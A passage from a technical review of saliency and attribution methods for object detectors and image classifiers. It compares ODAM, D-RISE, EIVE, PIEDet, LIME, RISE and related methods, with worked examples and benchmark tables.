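| ODAM on a retrained detector | 74.45 | 46.66 | 93.3% | 79.6% | 94.7% |

ODAM leads D-RISE by 56 points on energy inside the box, but by 7 points on insertion and less than 1 on deletion. Judging the methods by energy alone would greatly overestimate the difference in faithfulness.

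In the user study, participants looked at a heat map and drew a box around the person they thought the detector had found. ODAM's maps clearly show which person that is, but so does the detector's own box, and the test does not measure whether users understood why the detector found that person. In a separate study, 40 people ranked maps for 120 objects by how reasonably they explained the detection. ODAM came first in 53.8% of the rankings and D-RISE in 35.1%, which is evidence that people find ODAM's maps plausible.

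The retrained detector in the last row comes from a procedure called Odam-Train. It adds two terms to the training loss, which compare the heat maps of different predictions by their cosine similarity:

$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = -\sum \log \cos(H_{\mathrm{best}}, H_{\mathrm{same}}), \qquad L_{\mathrm{sep}} = -\sum \log\big(1-\cos(H_{\mathrm{best}}, H_{\mathrm{other}})\big)$$

$H_{\mathrm{best}}$ is the map of the prediction that fits an object best, $H_{\mathrm{same}}$ is the map of another prediction for the same object, and $H_{\mathrm{other}}$ is the map of a prediction for a different object. Two objects add 2.3 to the loss if their maps have a similarity of 0.9, but only about 0.1 if the similarity is 0.1. Training therefore makes the maps of neighbouring people less similar.

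Non-maximum suppression often deletes one of two people who overlap heavily, but a version that also compares their heat maps can keep both. In crowded scenes, this version raised the share of heavily overlapping people that FCOS found from 61.6% to 75.1%. The retraining hardly changed average precision with ordinary suppression (87.8 before and 87.5 after).

The retrained version is harder to defend as an explanation. Insertion and deletion scores both got worse, and Zhao and Chan acknowledge a trade-off, because a map that separates objects cleanly implies that the detector does not use context. The maps also describe the retrained detector, so they do not help an engineer who needs to explain the one already in use.

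### How region pooling confines a map to the box

Two-stage detectors can also limit the area that a heat map covers. After Faster R-CNN proposes a region, region pooling resamples the part of the shared feature map under that region to a small fixed grid, 7 by 7 cells in the version that Zhao and Chan examined. The second stage computes the class from those 49 cells. A heat map calculated on this grid has no cells outside the proposed region, so all its energy falls inside, even if the background determined the class.

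Going back one step to the shared feature map barely helps. If $r$ is the proposed region and $h$ is the second stage, then

$$Y = h(\mathrm{pool}(A, r)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{ijk}} = 0 \ \text{ for every cell } (i,j) \text{ that pooling does not use}$$

Standard implementations treat the coordinates of $r$ as fixed in this calculation, so the gradient is zero on the map outside $r$. In versions that interpolate between cells, the gradient can be nonzero slightly past the edge.

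The restriction applies to cells, and each cell depends on a much larger patch of the image. The 228-pixel receptive field mentioned earlier for Faster R-CNN combines three cells in each direction, spaced 16 pixels apart, so a single cell of the shared map depends on a patch 228 − 32 = 196 pixels wide and high. For a box 100 pixels wide and high, the pooled features can therefore depend on the image up to almost 100 pixels beyond each side, an area about nine times the size of the box, although the nearer pixels have most of the influence. If the wet road beside a pedestrian's feet affects the detection, the heat map will show this evidence at the feet, inside the box.

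Pooling also breaks the first step of G-CAME. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Efficient and Concise Explanations for Object Detection with Gaussian-Class Activation Mapping Explainer* (2024) that in Faster R-CNN the gradient is nonzero in many cells, so it no longer identifies the object's centre. They instead use the cell with the highest gradient, assuming that relevant features lie around it. If that cell is at a pedestrian's head, the mask will fade out the feet.

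An analyst can loosen the restriction by computing the map at an earlier layer, where each gradient has spread through more convolutions. Zhao and Chan compared several layers and found that the later ones, including region pooling, gave smoother and more concentrated maps. At the pooled layer, the concentration comes partly from the architecture, so it should not count as evidence that the detector ignored the background.

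### Attention maps in detection transformers

DETR and its successors have no region pooling. Each of their slots, which returns one object or nothing, draws on the encoded image through cross-attention. In decoder layer $l$, the weights are

$$A_l = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_{l-1}K^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where $Q_{l-1}$ holds one vector per slot, $K$ one vector per image location, and $d$ is the length of these vectors. Each row of $A_l$ is already a heat map for one slot. Xiang, Li and Dai (2026), in *EIVE*, turn these rows into explanations without gradients or masking. Some newer detectors sample only a few locations per slot, and for those EIVE places each weight at its sampled location.

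EIVE first selects the slot that best matches the object, which is the one with the highest product of class probability and IoU between its box and the target box. It then takes that slot's maps from all six decoder layers and gives more weight to layers whose prediction fits the object better. It combines the maps using both an arithmetic mean, which keeps locations that were important in at least one layer, and a geometric mean, which favours locations that were important in every layer. The final score is the square root of the product of the two means.

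If two layers have equal weight, a location on the object with a weight of 0.40 in both gets a final score of 0.40. A background location with a weight of 0.40 in one layer and 0.01 in the other has an arithmetic mean of 0.205 and a geometric mean of 0.063, which give a final score of 0.11. EIVE thus gives higher scores to locations with high weights in all layers, and reduces the score of background with a high weight in only one.

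The COCO tests covered five detectors, three of which appear below. The tests included only correct detections, with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. The insertion and deletion metrics measure class confidence. The times exclude the detector's ordinary run.

| Detector | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Highest point on the object | Energy on the object | Seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
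| DETR | ODAM | 0.178 | 0.768 | 59.8% | 25.7% | 0.175 |
| | D-RISE | 0.177 | 0.773 | 59.3% | 9.4% | 18.0 |
| | EIVE | 0.229 | 0.730 | 84.8% | 77.4% | 0.044 |
| Deformable DETR | ODAM | 0.273 | 0.332 | 75.1% | 30.1% | 0.230 |
| | D-RISE | 0.270 | 0.320 | 69.0% | 10.1% | 42.4 |
| | EIVE | 0.387 | 0.321 | 99.6% | 91.6% | 0.076 |
| DINO | ODAM | 0.278 | 0.325 | 81.9% | 34.7% | 0.254 |
| | D-RISE | 0.246 | 0.319 | 72.0% | 11.1% | 55.7 |
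| | EIVE | 0.318 | 0.322 | 72.6% | 75.9% | 0.078 |

EIVE was the fastest method on all five detectors, at 0.044 to 0.078 seconds per object. Its lead over ODAM was smaller on the larger images of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, where EIVE took 0.34 seconds for DETR and ODAM took 0.45. On faithfulness, EIVE had the best class insertion score on three of the five detectors, but the best class deletion score only on DETR. VPS, a perturbation method, had a better insertion score than EIVE for DETR, at 0.238.

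The choice of layer may explain part of EIVE's advantage on location. Xiang and colleagues computed the ODAM maps at the last stage of the backbone, and 26% to 35% of the maps' energy fell on the object. Zhao and Chan used a later set of feature maps in FCOS and reported 73.1%. The results are not directly comparable because the detectors differ, but a later layer could also have given Xiang and colleagues more concentrated ODAM maps.

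The effect of EIVE's own design is easier to isolate. On Deformable DETR, replacing a plain average of the layers with the full combination raised energy on the object from 74.5% to 91.6%, while the pointing game score stayed at about 99.5%. The comparison does not include insertion or deletion, so it shows that the combination makes the maps more compact, but not whether it makes them more faithful.

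As with question answering, a high attention weight on a location does not guarantee that the location contributed much to the output. When Zhao and Chan compared DETR's attention with gradient-based maps, the encoder's attention sometimes covered surroundings that had little effect on the class score. The decoder's attention covered all the extremities of a zebra, whereas ODAM showed which parts determined the right edge of its box. DETR's encoder also mixes information from across the image before the decoder uses it, so a decoder weight on the zebra's location can reflect evidence from the grass.

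EIVE's maps sometimes show context. In one image, DETR labelled a person as a bed, and the attention of the slot that made this prediction covered a quilt, a pillow and a wooden board. For this analysis, Xiang and colleagues displayed only the last layer, without the combination step that favours agreement between layers.

They also propose a training procedure that penalises attention far from the labelled box. With one input size, it raised Deformable DETR's average precision on COCO from 38.2% to 39.6% and energy on the object from 79.5% to 93.8%. But the training loss optimises almost directly for higher energy on the object, so that increase is weak evidence of a better explanation.

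### Prototypes built into the detector

A related group changed the detector itself so that its class scores could serve as the explanation. Xiang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *PIEDet*, start from a one-stage detector of the YOLOv8 type. At each of its three levels of resolution, PIEDet learns one vector, called a prototype, for every class and one for the background. It then compares the features $z_{ij}$ at each location with the prototype $\hat p_k$ of class $k$:

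$$S_{k,ij} = \sigma\big(\langle z_{ij}, \hat p_k\rangle + b_k\big)$$

Here $b_k$ is a learned constant and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The same scores decide the class, and averaging them over the three levels gives the heat map. PIEDet has scores across the whole image. Earlier detectors with prototypes mostly used the pooled features of Faster R-CNN, which confines their explanations to the proposed regions, as Xiang and colleagues point out.

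These scores are part of the detector's computation, so they need no separate estimate. But the formula is nearly the same as the last layer of an ordinary one-stage detector, which also multiplies the features by a vector for each class and adds a constant. The map shows where the detector finds a class but not which pixels caused that result, because $z_{ij}$ depends on a whole receptive field. One map also covers all objects of a class, so it cannot separate two people, which is the problem ODAM was designed to solve.

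Training also directs the map towards objects. One loss term encourages high responses to a class at locations well inside its labelled boxes and low responses elsewhere. A second keeps the prototypes of different classes distinct, and a third component matches each level to objects of a suitable size. Together, the three raised average precision from 64.4% to 69.1% on ExDark, a set of dark photographs, and from 58.9% to 63.7% on photographs with artificial fog. Each map shows only the response to a class, so it cannot indicate that fog weakened a detection.

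In tests of faithfulness, PIEDet had better class insertion scores than ODAM on two of three datasets, and ODAM had better class deletion scores on all three. Xiang and colleagues used each class map in these tests to explain all correct detections of that class, so the scores do not measure how well PIEDet explains a single object. On ExDark, PIEDet used about 1 gigabyte of memory, while ODAM used more than 9. PIEDet took 1,314 seconds to produce the maps, compared with 2,044 for ODAM and 38,769 for D-RISE.

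### What access to the internals costs, and what it offers

All these methods need the model's weights, or at least software that exposes its internal values, so they do not work on a detector available only through a web interface. A new architecture usually requires new code. For example, Nguyen and colleagues needed a replacement rule for the object's centre when they moved from YOLOX to Faster R-CNN. EIVE needs a decoder with slots, and PIEDet needs a retrained detector. The analyst also has to choose a layer, and two defensible choices can produce different maps of the same detection.

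Missed objects are a further difficulty for G-CAME and ODAM, which start from the score of a detection. If the detector missed a cyclist, its final output contains no score for that cyclist. An analyst with access to the internals can look for a candidate box that a filter discarded and compute the gradient of its score. In Faster R-CNN, however, the first stage may not have proposed a region over the cyclist, in which case the second stage never computed a score to explain. PIEDet partly addresses this, since its class maps cover the whole image whether or not the detector returned a box.

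Filters also interrupt the gradient in detection-based models. If the later stages are differentiable, an engineer can start from the braking score instead of a single detection and trace it back through the region features. But in the earlier fog example, the pedestrian's confidence was 0.41 and the threshold was 0.50, so a tiny change in confidence had no effect on the braking score. The gradient was therefore zero, even though a rise of 0.10 might have made the car brake.

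The main advantage of model-specific methods is speed. One minute of video at ten frames per second, with ten objects in each frame, contains 6,000 detections. At the average times measured for DETR, EIVE would explain all of them in 4.4 minutes and ODAM in 17.5 minutes, while D-RISE would take 30 hours. Some model-specific methods are slow despite having access to the detector's internals, because they also run long searches. BBAM, which optimises a sparse mask for each detection, took 81 seconds per prediction in a test on Faster R-CNN, while ODAM took 0.21 seconds.

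Internal access also lets an engineer investigate more specific questions than which pixels mattered. Separate maps for the class and the four edges can show that a detector recognised a surfboard from the board itself but used the horizon to place its right edge. Maps from successive layers can help trace where background evidence enters a box's features. To find out how much that evidence affects the detection, the engineer still has to change the background and rerun the detector.

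## Explaining any model by changing its input

Running a model on altered images requires no access to its internals, so the same procedure works on a transformer, a steering regressor or a detector behind a web interface. Most model-agnostic image explanation builds on LIME and RISE, which mask random parts of an image hundreds or thousands of times and estimate from the outputs how much each part matters. All their evidence therefore comes from artificially damaged images.

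### LIME fits a linear model to masked copies

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for "any classifier or regressor". They assumed that even a complicated model may behave simply for inputs close to the one in question. For images, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments, usually superpixels.
2. Choose a random subset of the segments and mask them, for example by painting them grey.
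3. Run the model on the masked copy and record the output. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically about 1,000 times.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which segments were visible. Its coefficients are the segments' scores.

Let $z'$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which segments are visible, and let $z$ be the corresponding masked image. LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that solves

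$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

The sum is the weighted squared error of $g$ as an approximation of the model $f$. $D$ is a distance between the masked copy and the original, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in the paper by limiting the explanation to a fixed number of segments, ten in the image examples.

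The wet-road example shows what this adds to an object list. With the road as a third segment, the eight possible copies have these braking scores:

| | Road masked | Road visible |
|---|---|---|
| Neither object visible | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pedestrian only | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Car only | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.80 |

A linear model with a constant of 0.10 and coefficients of 0.20 for the pedestrian, 0.10 for the car and 0.40 for the road reproduces every entry. Its error is zero however the copies are weighted, so without a complexity penalty LIME returns exactly these coefficients and attributes the full 57% of the rise to the road.

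Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people can use such scores to spot a model that relies on the background. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it labelled animals by whether there was snow in the picture. The researchers showed 27 people ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

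### RISE averages the masks

RISE does not need a segmentation or a linear model. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average output over all masked copies in which that pixel is visible. With $N$ random masks $M_i$, the estimate for pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M]\cdot N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x\odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

where $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average value of a mask, 0.5 in their experiments. The software first draws a grid of 7 by 7 random zeros and ones. It then enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, smooths the transitions and crops the result at a random offset. For an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers about 32 pixels. Masking every pixel independently would need far more samples, and small scattered changes can also disturb a network's output in misleading ways.

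The method needs many queries. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Some maps were still noisy, especially when a photograph contained objects of different sizes. Adding masks reduces this noise slowly, because halving the random error of an average takes four times as many samples.

RISE scores have to be read differently from LIME scores. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the smoothing, a pixel's RISE score is the mean prediction when that pixel is included. In the braking example, this gives 0.55 for the pedestrian, 0.50 for the car and 0.65 for the road. A region with no influence would get 0.45, the average over all eight copies. The scores rank the regions correctly, but they do not add up to the rise in output, and a reader who doesn't know the average could mistake a score of 0.45 for a sign of substantial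 influence. Subtracting the average gives 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20, which are in the correct proportions.

### Agnostic about the model, but not about the image

LIME makes no assumptions about the model's architecture, but it does assume that the important influences in an image are segments, or superpixels, that can be present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of superpixels cannot explain the label. Fog, dim light and the wetness of a road raise the same difficulty.

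The segments therefore limit which influences LIME can identify, just as a list of objects does. But the segments cover the whole image, so at worst LIME assigns the road's influence to a badly shaped patch, whereas an object list can omit the road altogether. RISE doesn't use segments, but it makes the same underlying assumption, since it also measures only the effect of hiding parts of the image.

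### Masked images unlike any photograph

A street with half its segments painted grey is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output on it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on real streets. The mask can also create shapes that affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues note that an oval patch of image on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to predict "balloon". They start their insertion test from a blurred image partly to avoid this, because the added regions then have no sharp edges.

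The fill colour also matters. By default, LIME's software paints each segment in its own average colour. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, point out that LIME struggles when the replacement resembles the original. This particularly affects non-object regions, because a patch of clear sky or grey road still looks like sky or road when painted in its average colour. Default LIME is therefore likely to underrate the regions that an object list omits. A black fill avoids this problem in daylight but hides very little of a dark road at night.

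No single colour solves the problem. Lindl and colleagues tried eight fills, including black, the average colour of the whole image and the average of the neighbouring segments, on a photograph that a classifier had labelled "band-aid". None of the resulting explanations ranked the band-aid first, although the classifier's gradients suggested that the band-aid influenced the output.

The proposed remedy, LILI, uses a generative model to fill the masked segments with plausible content based on the surroundings. LILI did rank the band-aid first. Across 10,000 photographs, its altered copies were also much closer to real images, as measured by Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of realism where lower is better. LILI scored 6.7, ordinary LIME 30.5, and an older inpainting version of LIME 56.5, so inpainting helps only if the generative model is good.

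The gain in the explanations themselves was smaller. Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 images to its highest-scoring region and measured the ratio of the crop's area to the probability the classifier gave it, where lower is better. On a logarithmic scale, the average score was −1.82 for the best version of LILI and −1.63 for LIME, which means LILI's ratio was about 17% lower. LILI also took about 12 seconds per image, compared with 4.4 for LIME, and its rankings varied slightly more between runs.

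Inpainting can restore what the mask was supposed to remove. In one photograph, thin edges of three rose hips remained visible around the mask, and the inpainting model reconstructed the fruit from them. Extending the mask by a few pixels solved this. The problem is harder to fix with a wet road. If LIME masks one segment of the road, the model will probably fill it with more wet road to match the rest, and the segment's score will be close to zero even if the water determined the decision. To test the water's effect, an analyst has to mask the whole road or replace it with a dry one.

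### Segments that are too coarse or too fine

A superpixel algorithm groups pixels by colour and position, without regard to what they show. *LIMEcraft* (2021) notes that different objects sometimes end up in one superpixel. If a pedestrian's dark trousers merge with the dark road behind them, the two share one score. Making the segments too small splits an object's score among many pieces. If the road in the braking example were divided into 40 equal pieces, each would get 0.01, a tenth of the car's score, and a display of the top ten segments might show little of the road.

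In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of segments matters. They trained a ResNet-50 to sort scanned pages into 16 types and used LIME to explain its output on invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike. They compared two common superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with boxes around printed text, a regular grid, and combinations in which a grid divides the space outside the text boxes. The first column of numbers gives the average rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means an identical ranking.

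| Segments | Agreement between runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and a 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

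The model and the explanation method are the same in every row, yet agreement between runs ranges from 0.43 to 0.98. The segments also determined what an analyst could discover. Pages in this collection often carry identification codes, a known shortcut for classifiers. The text boxes exposed the model's use of these codes, but superpixels often obscured it.

Text boxes alone gave the best results overall, but, like an object list, they leave out the background, so margins, ruled lines and blank space get no score. Adding the background as a single segment made the insertion and deletion scores much worse. This may be partly because Telnoff and colleagues masked segments in black, so masking the background blacked out most of a white page. A driving analyst who treats everything outside the objects as one segment could run into a similar problem. Dividing the background into 16 cells recovered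 much of the loss while still covering the page.

The simplest way to address this problem is to tune the segmentation algorithm. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019), which used biological images, adjusting Quickshift's settings improved LIME's result by 36.55% over the default. *LIMEcraft* lets an expert draw the segments by hand, but the expert may draw only what seems important. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras et al., 2024) describes a third approach, MFPP, which generates masks as RISE does but from segmentations at several scales. Coarse segments can then capture the whole road, while fine ones can capture a small sign. MFPP has to create new masks for every image, and finer segments take more time.

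### Different answers from the same image

LIME masks segments at random, so two runs on the same image can rank the segments differently. *SAM* (2020) reported that LIME's maps often change with the random seed and the number of samples. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one image with 16,384 samples each, far more than usual. The overlap between the two explanations, calculated with the IoU formula, was below 0.4. For two lists of ten segments, that would mean at most five in common.

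They trace the problem to the weights. With their distance measure and a kernel width $\sigma$ of 0.25, a copy with only one masked segment has a weight of $e^{-16}$, or about one ten-millionth. In an image with 20 segments, a typical copy has ten masked and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. Nearly all the copies therefore have almost no influence, and the complexity penalty pushes the scores towards zero.

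Tan and colleagues propose to build the weighting into the sampling. Their version keeps each segment visible with probability

$$P(z'_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and then counts all copies equally. With $\sigma = 1$ the probability is 0.73, so a typical copy of the 20-segment image has about five masked segments and every run of the model contributes. At $\sigma = 0.25$, however, almost every copy would be the unaltered image, so the analyst also has to widen the kernel. Another version of GLIME samples small changes around the original image and needs no fill colour. It measures how the output reacts to slight changes, which is a different question from what happens when a region disappears.

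Lindl and colleagues found less instability. They explained each of 100 images ten times with LIME's default settings, and the rankings agreed with a coefficient of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. However, they compared only the ten segments with the largest average scores, which are the easiest to rank consistently. The distance measure also matters. With the measure that Telnoff and colleagues used and a kernel width of 1, a copy with ten of 20 segments masked still has a weight of about 0.04. Their Quickshift explanations were unstable even so, which means tiny weights cannot be the only cause. Instability evidently depends on the image, the segments and the settings. The practical response is to run LIME several times and discard differences in rank that do not recur.

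Agreement between runs doesn't show that an explanation is right. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) compared segmentation methods over eight runs on a photograph of a gorilla. A segmentation foundation model, a large network that outlines things in almost any image, produced segments that gave steady scores and picked out the gorilla clearly. An older method called Watershed was also fairly stable, but only because its segments were so broad. In the document experiment, too, the 16-cell grid was the most consistent, but the text boxes did better on both insertion and deletion.

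### Regions that matter only together

A linear model gives each segment one coefficient, so it cannot represent an effect that depends on a combination of segments. In the second version of the braking example, the wet road adds its 0.40 only when the pedestrian is visible. If LIME weights all copies equally, it gives the pedestrian 0.40, the road 0.20 and the car 0.10, the same as the Shapley values. If it gives nearly all the weight to the copies closest to the original, the values are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, the effects of removing each region alone. These add up to 1.10, although the score rose by 0.70. Both results are calculated correctly, but the kernel width determines which effects LIME measures, and the analyst seldom sees that a choice was made.

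The same setting matters when either of two objects is enough. For the pedestrian and the cyclist in the earlier example, equal weights reproduce the Shapley values, while a narrow kernel reproduces the effects of removing each object alone and makes both look unimportant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful if the real model is highly nonlinear even near the image. They suggest measuring how well $g$ predicts the real model's outputs on the masked copies and showing the result to the user. A poor fit suggests that the segments' effects depend on one another.

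Another approach is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail on extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. Finding the groups is difficult. An image with 64 segments has 2,016 pairs, which a computer can check, but about 4.4 billion sets of eight.

*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, which searches these sets by trial and selection. TRACE fixes the number of regions, draws random sets of that size and runs the model on each with only its regions visible. It keeps the sets with the highest output, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. Unlike a search that adds the single best region at each step, TRACE can find two regions that are useless alone but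 decisive together. It returns the best set it tried, though a better one may exist.

Applying a single mask from TRACE corrected 94.44% of the hallucinated answers tested from one model that answers questions about images, and 96.00% of those from another. In one example, starting an ordinary search from TRACE's set also raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. This increase is partly expected, because TRACE selects sets by nearly the same quantity that the insertion test measures. The corrections are stronger evidence that the selected regions mattered to the answers, although a mask could also change an answer by making the image look strange.

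### Deception and the impossibility theorems

The failures so far are accidental, but *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model's owner can also cause one deliberately, making a biased model's explanations look innocuous while its predictions stay biased. SHAP is a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. Tan and colleagues point out that one member, KernelSHAP, has the same form as LIME but with different weights and no complexity penalty.

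Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined a more basic limit, which holds even when nobody is cheating. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as the training images or a black image:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[f(X)\big]$$

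An attribution method is linear if each feature's score depends only on that feature's term whenever the model is a plain sum of one term per feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline reaches beyond the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition.

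Under these assumptions, suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide between two claims about the model near $x$, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first claim when the second is true. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin flip achieves 0.5 on both, and by the theorem, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better combination.

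For example, suppose two models each have one feature, and both output 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the actual input. Completeness fixes the feature's score at 0.5 in both. The first model's output might rise steadily and still be rising at the input, while the second's might rise to 0.9 and be falling when it reaches 0.7. A small increase in the feature would then raise the first model's output and lower the second's, even though the scores are the same.

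The result is narrower than the paper's title. It shows that the scores alone cannot guarantee a correct answer for every model in a rich class, but they may still often be right for the models people actually train. It also does not cover LIME or RISE, whose scores need not add up to the required difference. Finally, it concerns gradual changes to a feature, whereas a segment in these methods is either visible or masked.

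Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on the images. The image results are weak evidence about whether LIME can identify a wet road, because the tests concerned single pixels and this version of LIME added random noise to pixels instead of masking segments.

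They suggest stating the question exactly and querying the model directly. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a given size more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for narrow questions, such as whether the water on one road changed one braking score. A few carefully edited images with a dry road would answer that question more directly than thousands of random masks.

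## Applying black-box explanation to object detectors

RISE and LIME explain a classifier by measuring how one output, such as the probability of "sheep", changes across many masked copies of the image. A detector has no single output to track this way, because masking changes which boxes it predicts.

Suppose a detector finds a sink in a photograph of a kitchen. If a mask hides part of the counter, the sink's box may shift by a few pixels, shrink, disappear or take the label "bowl". The new output doesn't show which box, if any, corresponds to the original detection, so an explanation method needs a rule for choosing one and measuring how closely it matches.

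### How D-RISE scores a masked image

Petsiuk and colleagues supply such a rule in D-RISE, which otherwise works much like RISE:

1. Write the detection as a target vector with its box, its class and an objectness of 1.
2. Draw random masks and run the detector on each masked copy of the image.
3. Compare every candidate box in the copy with the target, and keep the highest similarity.
4. Add up the masks, weighting each by the similarity it produced.

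With $L$ for a box, $P$ for its list of class probabilities and $O$ for its objectness, the similarity between the target $d_t$ and a candidate $d_j$ is

$$s(d_t,d_j) = \mathrm{IoU}(L_t,L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t\cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

The middle factor is the cosine between the two lists of class probabilities. It is 1 if they have the same proportions and 0 if they have no class in common. For detectors that don't output an objectness score, such as Faster R-CNN, D-RISE drops the last factor. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a poor match on any one of them makes the similarity low.

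In the kitchen, one masked copy might produce these candidates for the sink:

| Candidate | Overlap | Cosine | Objectness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly shifted box, either a sink or a bowl | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.432 |
| Well-placed box with the label "oven" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.086 |
| Box around one corner of the sink | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.265 |

The first candidate has probabilities of 0.3 for "sink" and 0.4 for "bowl", so its cosine is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Its similarity is the highest, so the mask gets a weight of 0.432.

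The cosine depends only on the proportions between class probabilities. Probabilities of 0.03 and 0.04 would also give 0.6, so only the objectness score reflects a general loss of confidence. If a detector reports no objectness score, a mask could cut the probability of every object class to a tenth without changing the similarity, unless the class list includes a background class whose probability rises in response.

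With $w_i$ for the highest similarity under mask $M_i$, the saliency map is

$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i M_i$$

Suppose the detector scores the sink 0.80 when both the sink and the tap above it are visible, 0.43 with the sink alone, 0.05 with the tap alone and 0 with neither. With one mask of each kind, the scores from masks that show the sink add up to 1.23, and those from masks that show the tap add up to 0.85. A patch of wall that has no influence, and is visible half the time in each case, still gets 0.64. The map therefore ranks the regions correctly, but it doesn't give a value of zero to a region with no influence.

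This affects the energy-based pointing game. If the sink fills 10% of the picture and the tap 2%, only 17% of the map's total falls on the sink. Subtracting 0.64 from every pixel raises that to 93% without changing the pixels' ranking. Some of D-RISE's low energy scores in the earlier comparisons may come from this constant, depending on how the evaluators rescaled the maps.

### What the first experiments found

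Petsiuk and colleagues tested D-RISE on COCO in 2020, when few methods existed for explaining detectors. They compared it with plain gradients and Grad-CAM, applied to the class probability of each YOLOv3 detection:

| | Highest point inside the box | Highest point on the object's outline | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 73.0% | 52.0% | 0.046 | 0.456 |
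| Grad-CAM | 52.3% | 42.1% | 0.076 | 0.405 |
| D-RISE | 96.6% | 84.6% | 0.044 | 0.562 |

These baselines were weak because neither accounts for the box's position, and ODAM has since outperformed D-RISE on another detector. D-RISE also had an advantage in the last two columns because the tests measured the output with D-RISE's own similarity score. Even so, it beat plain gradients on deletion by only a tiny margin.

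The maps themselves were more informative. For each COCO class, Petsiuk and colleagues cropped the maps of all detections with some of their surroundings, scaled them to a common size and averaged them. The average map for "sink" had high values above the box. They realised only then that annotators had left the tap out of the sink's box and that the detector had learned to use it anyway. COCO has no class for taps, so an explanation limited to COCO objects could not have revealed this. In other examples, the detector used ski poles to find skis, and the surroundings of a television led it to detect a microwave.

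In one test of D-RISE on missed objects, the detector missed a backpack, but the saliency map for the correct box highlighted the backpack's straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector recognised useful features and the failure came later, for instance in non-maximum suppression. A map with no clear highlighted region would suggest that the detector never learned the features.

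In another experiment, the researchers planted a false cue by placing a coloured marker at a top corner of the box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in the COCO images. They then trained YOLOv3 on the altered images for 50 epochs. On ordinary test images, the detector's average precision fell by 11.0% for hydrants and 12.7% for stop signs, which showed that it had come to depend on the marker. When they moved the marker, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the marker. The average map for hydrants also had a bright spot in the corner, so an engineer who did not know about the marker could have noticed the problem.

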